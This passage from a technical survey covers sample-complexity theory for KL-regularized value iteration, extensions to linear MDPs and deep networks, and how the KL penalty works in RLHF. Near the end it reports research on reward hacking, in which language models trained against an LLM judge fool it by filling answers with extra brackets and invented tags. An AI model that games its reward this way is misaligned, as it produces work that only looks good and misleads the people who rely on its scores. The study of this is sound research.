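The authors could not say whether the limit is real or an artifact of their proof. There is some reason to think it comes from the proof. The bound H²/√M is based on the assumption that the errors of successive iterations all have the same sign. If the policies were fixed in advance, these errors would mostly cancel and leave about H/√M, so M would only have to be about H, and the next condition in the proof would be ε ≤ 1. But MDVI's policies depend on the samples and may favor actions whose errors happen to be positive, so the proof can't rely on the errors canceling.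 In the Garnet experiments, MDVI did well with M = 1, where H³ is 1,000, but random problems are weak evidence about the worst case.

### Linear MDPs and deep networks

Most real problems have too many state-action pairs for a table with one entry per pair. Kitamura and colleagues, a group that includes most of the 2022 authors, extended the result to linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, a known list of d features describes each pair, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. The Q-values are then linear too, so the learner fits d coefficients by regression. It samples only a small "core set" of pairs, chosen so that their features cover those of all the others. For d = 10, the core set has at most 66 pairs, however many states there are.

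Here, MDVI with ordinary least squares gives every pair an error bound that depends on the noisiest pair in the core set. Even pairs with little noise get the worst-case bound, so the total-variance technique no longer helps. Dividing each squared error in the regression by the variance of the optimal value at the next state makes the error bound at each pair proportional to that pair's own σ, which allows the technique to work again.

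The learner doesn't know this variance, so the algorithm runs in three stages:

1. It runs unweighted MDVI to get value estimates that are accurate to within √H/2.
2. It estimates the variance at each core pair by drawing two next states at a time and taking half the squared difference of their values.
3. It runs MDVI again with the resulting weights.

The total is about d²H³/ε² samples, which matches a known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier method for this setting needed d²H⁴/ε². The result again holds only in a narrow range, with ε at most 1/H, even though the output is a non-stationary policy. Liu and colleagues, whose own version of linear MDVI returns a single policy, also note this restriction.

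The case against ordinary regression rests on an upper bound, which can't prove that the method does worse, so the experiments matter. On 300 random linear MDPs built to be hard, Kitamura and colleagues found that MDVI with the ideal weights came very close to the optimum with M = 100. Unweighted MDVI was further off, and improved when they raised M to 1,000. Learned weights also beat no weights, but they matched the ideal weights only when the variance estimate was good, and 5,000 samples were too few for that. All these runs used the last policy, which their theorem doesn't cover.

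For deep learning, they trained a second network to predict the Q-network's squared error and weighted the loss by the inverse of that prediction, with limits to prevent extreme weights. They call this Deep Variance Weighting. In 20 small gridworlds, with 3 or 10 sampled next states per state-action pair, it brought Munchausen DQN closer to the optimum than uniform weights did, and about as close as ideal weights did. On the MinAtar games, with five runs per method, it improved both Munchausen DQN and ordinary DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning, in almost every game. The theory doesn't apply to these games because the agent has to explore for itself. Ordinary DQN has neither penalty, so its gain suggests that the weighting helps with or without KL regularization.

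### Value mirror descent

Jia and Lan (2026), in *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning*, reach H³/ε² with a method that looks much like MDVI. Like MDVI, it penalizes each new policy for its distance from the previous one, with the KL divergence as one possible measure, but it leaves this penalty out of the value estimate. It also keeps a state's old estimate and action probabilities whenever an update fails to improve the estimate.

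The sampled version relies on variance reduction, which MDVI was meant to avoid. It runs in epochs of about 9H iterations, each of which halves the error. With H = 100 and ε = 0.1, and no regularizer in the objective itself, this means 10 epochs of 900 iterations. (Liu and colleagues remark that the differences between successive Q-functions in their version of MDVI can themselves count as a form of variance reduction, so the contrast is mainly about epochs and reference batches.)

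Jia and Lan's theorem states no upper limit on ε, but each epoch of their algorithm opens with a batch of at least about H³ samples per pair, however large ε is. The count of H³/ε² therefore applies only for ε up to 1, the same range as Sidford and colleagues'. So an algorithm can penalize moving away from the previous policy and still have a wider range than MDVI's. Whether MDVI itself could have that range remains open, because Jia and Lan's algorithm also uses variance reduction and their paper does not analyze plain MDVI.

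The method adds a guarantee about the policy itself. The KL divergence of the optimal policy from the learned one stays below 5H log A, so the learned policy always gives the best action some probability. Jia and Lan argue that this makes it a good starting point for further training. MDVI's Algorithm 1 returns deterministic policies, which can give the best action zero probability. But the guarantee is weak. With two actions and H = 100, the bound is 347, which allows the best action a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁵⁰.

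Their analysis of inaccurate simulators matters more in practice, and it holds for any method, including MDVI. Suppose the simulator gives the machine a 0.9005 chance of surviving a day when the true chance is 0.9, and is about as accurate everywhere else. With H = 100, a policy that is ε-optimal in the simulator can fall short of the optimum in reality by up to ε + 20, out of a maximum value of 100. To keep the additional loss below 0.1, the survival probability would have to be right to within about 0.0000025.

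## Judging what the theorem says about the KL penalty in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model R(x,y) that predicts those choices from the prompt x and the response y. A reinforcement learning algorithm then treats the language model as a policy π and adjusts it to maximize

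$$\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The reference policy π<sub>ref</sub> is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The same argument that gave MDVI its softmax gives the best policy here:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

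Suppose the reference model gives one of two responses, which have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards 0 and 1. The best policy gives the second response 23% of the time with λ = 1 and 99.96% of the time with λ = 0.1.

The KL penalty in MDVI serves a different purpose from the one in RLHF, and the 2022 paper never mentions language models. The theorem therefore does not justify the RLHF penalty, though the shared use of KL can make it seem to.

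### A moving anchor and a fixed one

MDVI penalizes distance from the previous iteration's policy. Suppose that this is the only penalty (κ = 0) and that every Q-estimate equals R, as it would for a single response with a known reward. After k iterations the policy is proportional to π<sub>0</sub>·exp(kR/τ), so it converges to always giving the highest-reward response, and a larger τ only slows the convergence. RLHF's KL penalty toward the reference policy changes which policy is best, and its effect remains however long training runs.

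An algorithm can use both. If a reference KL with weight κ replaces MDVI's entropy bonus, the new policy in each state maximizes

$$\sum_a p(a)\Big[q_k(x,a)-\tau\log\frac{p(a)}{\pi_{k-1}(a\mid x)}-\kappa\log\frac{p(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\Big]$$

Collecting the log p(a) terms and dividing by τ+κ, as before, gives

$$\pi_k(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{k-1}(a\mid x)^{\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)^{1-\alpha}\;\exp\!\big(q_k(x,a)/(\tau+\kappa)\big)$$

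with α = τ/(τ+κ). A uniform reference policy turns this back into MDVI, because the entropy bonus is a reference KL towards uniform choice, up to a constant.

If training starts from the reference policy and the Q-values stay equal to R, the policy converges to π<sub>ref</sub>·exp(R/κ), normalized. This is the RLHF optimum with λ = κ. It doesn't depend on τ, so the KL penalty toward the previous policy affects only the intermediate policies. In the example with two responses, with τ = 0.9 and κ = 0.1, the second response has a probability of 23% after one iteration, 87% after five and 99.96% in the limit.

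Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use an update of exactly this form for language models. Five of them, including Geist, Azar and Munos, also co-wrote the 2022 paper. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the probability that a person prefers one response to another. Their target is a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons once the KL penalties are counted. With a step size η, their Nash-MD update is

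$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\lambda}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\lambda}\;\exp\!\big(\eta\,\mathcal P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)\big)$$

where π̃<sub>t</sub> is the normalized product of the first two factors and 𝒫 is the probability that a person prefers y to a response drawn from π̃<sub>t</sub>. Setting α = 1−ηλ and τ+κ = 1/η recovers the formula above, again with κ = λ.

Munos and colleagues show that after T iterations the KL divergence of the equilibrium from the current policy is at most 8/(λ²(T+1)). With λ = 0.1, that bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 iterations. They assume the preference probabilities are known, so their guarantee, unlike the 2022 theorem, gives no sample count.

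Ordinary RLHF also often keeps the policy close to both the reference policy and the current one. As Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, keeps each update close to the current policy. This limit on each update resembles the penalty in MDVI more closely than the reference KL does.

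### Which optimum counts

Kozuno and co-authors measure how far a policy's value falls short of the best value without any penalty. They use penalties to approach that best value, and in Algorithm 1 the penalties shrink to zero. RLHF theory usually includes the KL term in the objective and measures the shortfall from the regularized optimum, which takes fewer samples to approach.

The learner needs fewer samples with the KL penalty because its loss on the regularized objective shrinks roughly with the square of its error. Suppose two responses are equally good, the reference policy gives each half the time, and the learner overrates one of them by 0.1. With λ = 1, it gives that response 52.5% of the time and loses about 0.00125 on the regularized objective. If the error shrinks to 0.01, the loss shrinks a hundredfold. A greedy learner with the same errors could lose up to 0.1 and 0.01, so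 its loss would shrink only tenfold. Errors typically fall like 1/√n with n samples, so the regularized loss falls like 1/n, and the learner needs on the order of 1/ε samples to reduce it to ε, rather than 1/ε².

Zhao and colleagues proved this rate for contextual bandits, in which a learner sees a context (the prompt), makes one choice (the response) and receives a reward. Their method collects rated responses from the reference policy, fits a reward function, and uses the resulting policy to collect a second batch. The first batch contains about D²/λ² samples and the second about 1/(λε), ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the reward class.

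The coverage coefficient D² measures how well one can infer the reward of any other response from the reference policy's own responses. It bounds the squared difference between two candidate reward functions at any one prompt and response, relative to their average squared difference on the reference policy's responses. If the reference policy almost never produces some kind of response, D² can be huge. With D² = 100 and λ = 0.1, the first batch takes 10,000 samples, and the second is larger only when ε is below 0.001.

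The same rate holds when people compare two responses instead of rating them, but the sample sizes then include a factor of e<sup>B</sup>, where B is the largest possible reward. A matching lower bound shows that, for small ε, no method can improve on 1/(λε) in general.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability*, reach a sample complexity of order 1/ε from a fixed dataset under a weaker condition. The data need to cover only the responses that the optimal regularized policy would give, because the learner subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated reward. Their introduction distinguishes this setting from work that measures loss against the unregularized objective, for which 1/ε² is the best possible rate, and places the 2022 paper and its two predecessors from 2019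 and 2020 in that second group.

Problems with many steps are harder. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) proves a 1/ε rate for Q-learning from fixed data if the data cover the regularized optimum. The bound for the simplest version contains a factor of exp(H(H+1)/λ), where H is the number of steps. For ten steps and λ = 1, that is about 6 × 10⁴⁷. Lowering the estimates to allow for uncertainty removes this factor and leaves a factor of H⁷.

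For the simulator setting of the 2022 theorem, Liu has found the rate, up to logarithms:

$$\frac{XA\,H^3}{\varepsilon\,\max\{\varepsilon,\lambda\}}$$

plus a smaller term of order XA·H. The lower bound matches for ε up to a constant times the smaller of H and H²/λ, and it holds even for learners that choose each query after seeing earlier answers. Previous 1/ε guarantees for this setting scaled with H⁵.

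With λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the denominator is 0.01, compared with 0.0001 without regularization, so the learner needs 100 times fewer samples.

However, that sample count is for approximating the regularized optimum. For a uniform reference policy and two actions, with λ = 1 and H = 100, the regularized optimum can fall short of the unregularized one by as much as 69, out of a maximum value of 100. Approximating the unregularized optimum requires the λ of about ε/(H log A) given earlier. Because this λ is smaller than ε, the maximum in the denominator is ε and the sample count returns to H³/ε². Liu notes that this agrees with the 2022 theorem.

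At the other extreme, Liu shows that the reference policy is within H³/(8λ) of the regularized optimum. With H = 10 and λ = 1,250, the reference policy is 0.1-optimal, so the learner needs no data to reach that accuracy.

So the 1/ε results neither contradict the theorem nor follow from it. Liu's upper bound comes from the model-based method and leaves open whether an MDVI-style algorithm could match it.

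### Random transitions and wrong rewards

The theorem assumes the rewards are known, so all its sampling error comes from random next states. The consequences for language models described below are inferences from the formulas, not results from the 2022 paper.

When a language model writes a response, the state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) so far, and the action is the next token. Appending a given token to a given state always leads to the same next state. One query therefore gives the next state exactly, so the error e<sub>k</sub> is zero and MDVI has no transition noise to average out. Many RLHF papers simplify further by treating the whole response as one action, which leaves no next state.

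Transition noise returns when the model talks with a user over several turns or calls tools such as a search engine, because their replies can vary. Even then, no state repeats, because the state is the full transcript, which only gets longer. Part of the H³ in Liu's bound comes from trajectories that revisit the same noisy state-action pair about H times. In his simulations, the loss at a fixed sample size grew like H³ on a problem with loops. When he unrolled the loops so that no state could recur, the corresponding constant grew only like H².

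RLHF training has another source of randomness because it samples a few responses per prompt and estimates the gradient from them. A penalty for moving away from the previous policy may well help with that noise. But MDVI's update compares all actions in a state exactly, so the theorem doesn't cover this case.

The main unknown in RLHF is the reward. Random disagreement among human raters shrinks with more data, but a reward model can also be consistently wrong, for example by overrating long answers. Let b(x,y) be an error that stays the same from one iteration to the next. For a single response, the average that MDVI forms is then

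$$\frac{\sum_j\alpha^j\,(q_{k-j}+b)}{\sum_j\alpha^j}=\frac{\sum_j\alpha^j\,q_{k-j}}{\sum_j\alpha^j}+b$$

and b survives in full for any α and any number of iterations. (An error that is equal for all responses to a prompt does no harm, because it doesn't change their ranking.)

The reference KL limits the damage from reward errors. In the RLHF optimum, overrating one response by 0.3 multiplies its odds against a correctly rated one by exp(0.3/λ), which is 1.35 for λ = 1 and about 20 for λ = 0.1. With only a previous-policy KL, the factor after k updates is exp(0.3k/τ), which grows without limit as training continues. But a large λ reduces the policy's sensitivity to real differences in quality just as much.

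### Tables and free queries

The theorem's bound on the number of samples grows in proportion to XA, the number of state-action pairs in the table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so a bound of this kind is of no practical use for a language model. The bandit results above replace XA with a measure of how rich the class of reward functions is, and the linear version of MDVI replaces it with the number of features. Neither covers the training of a neural network, where an update computed from some prompts also changes the policy on others.

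The theorem's assumption of free queries fits single-turn text well, since a program can restart the model from any partial response. But the learner gains no new information from these queries, because the next state is already known. The costly query is asking a person which response is better, and the theorem doesn't include it. In conversations, the transitions are random, but nobody can return a user to an earlier moment and draw a fresh reply. Software tools are closer to the theorem's simulator if developers can save and restore the tools' state.

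### The reference KL in language-model training

The theory leaves out how to implement the reference KL, so experiments have to settle it. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Comedy of Estimators*. Nobody can compute the KL exactly over all possible responses, so training programs estimate it from sampled ones. Two common estimates are −log r and r − 1 − log r, where r is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the current model's. Both are right on average, but the gradient depends on whether the program subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss function.

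They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with λ between 0.05 and 1:

| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| −log r | Correct gradient, stable | Zero gradient on average, often unstable |
| r − 1 − log r | Biased gradient, collapsed | Biased gradient, stable |

Adding −log r to the loss is equivalent to using no penalty, but with extra noise. Of the two stable versions, the one with the correct gradient did better. For Qwen at λ = 0.05, its relative gains over the other were 6.21% on mathematics tests and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gains were 15.94% and 3.65%. These figures compare two ways of applying the penalty, so they don't show whether using a penalty is better than using none.

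In both stable versions, a larger λ lowered the scores. In a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, training without the KL penalty did best. In asynchronous training, where the responses come from an out-of-date copy of the model, the penalty stabilized runs that were unstable without it. A program checked the answers in these experiments, so Shah and colleagues did not test whether the penalty protects against a faulty reward model.

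Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) did test this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward by exploiting its errors. Their alternative to the KL penalty, gradient regularization, penalizes large gradients and so steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where they expect the reward model to be less accurate. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school math problems with two kinds of reward. One came from fixed rules that check the answer and its format. The other replaced the answer check with a score from another language model, which the trained model could fool. The table gives the true accuracy on test problems:

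| Reward and model size | No penalty | Reference KL | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, 0.5 billion parameters | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The larger model started at 37.5%, so training against the judge without a penalty nearly destroyed its ability to solve the problems. Models trained this way exploited the judge by, for example, filling their answers with extra brackets and invented tags. The reference KL prevented most of the damage. With the rule-based reward, the reference KL was useless or harmful. One would expect these results if the penalty mainly guards against errors in the reward. The evidence is limited because the larger model's results come from single runs and the authors did not tune λ for these problems.

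They did tune it in a more typical RLHF test, which scored models by how often a judge preferred their responses to reference responses. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, had a win rate of 44.2% without a penalty, 52.8% with the reference KL and 59.2% with gradient regularization. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the KL penalty, while the Kimi K2 team kept it.

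The same paper also tests reference resets, which resemble MDVI's moving anchor. The current policy becomes the new reference at regular intervals, typically every 200 training steps. If each round reached its optimum, k rounds with penalty strength λ would end at the same policy as a single round with strength λ/k, so by this formula alone, resets only weaken the penalty.

In practice, resets did more. When summarizing Reddit posts, they raised the win rate of a model with 1 billion parameters from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed λ matched them. Lowering λ on a schedule that should have led to the same optimum also helped, but less. The authors explain that each long round settles in a flatter region, where the reward model is more accurate, and the next round starts from there. This mechanism differs from the averaging of transition noise in the 2022 theorem. For the largest model, however,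 resets reached a win rate of only 49.2% in the same test, below the 52.8% of a fixed reference.
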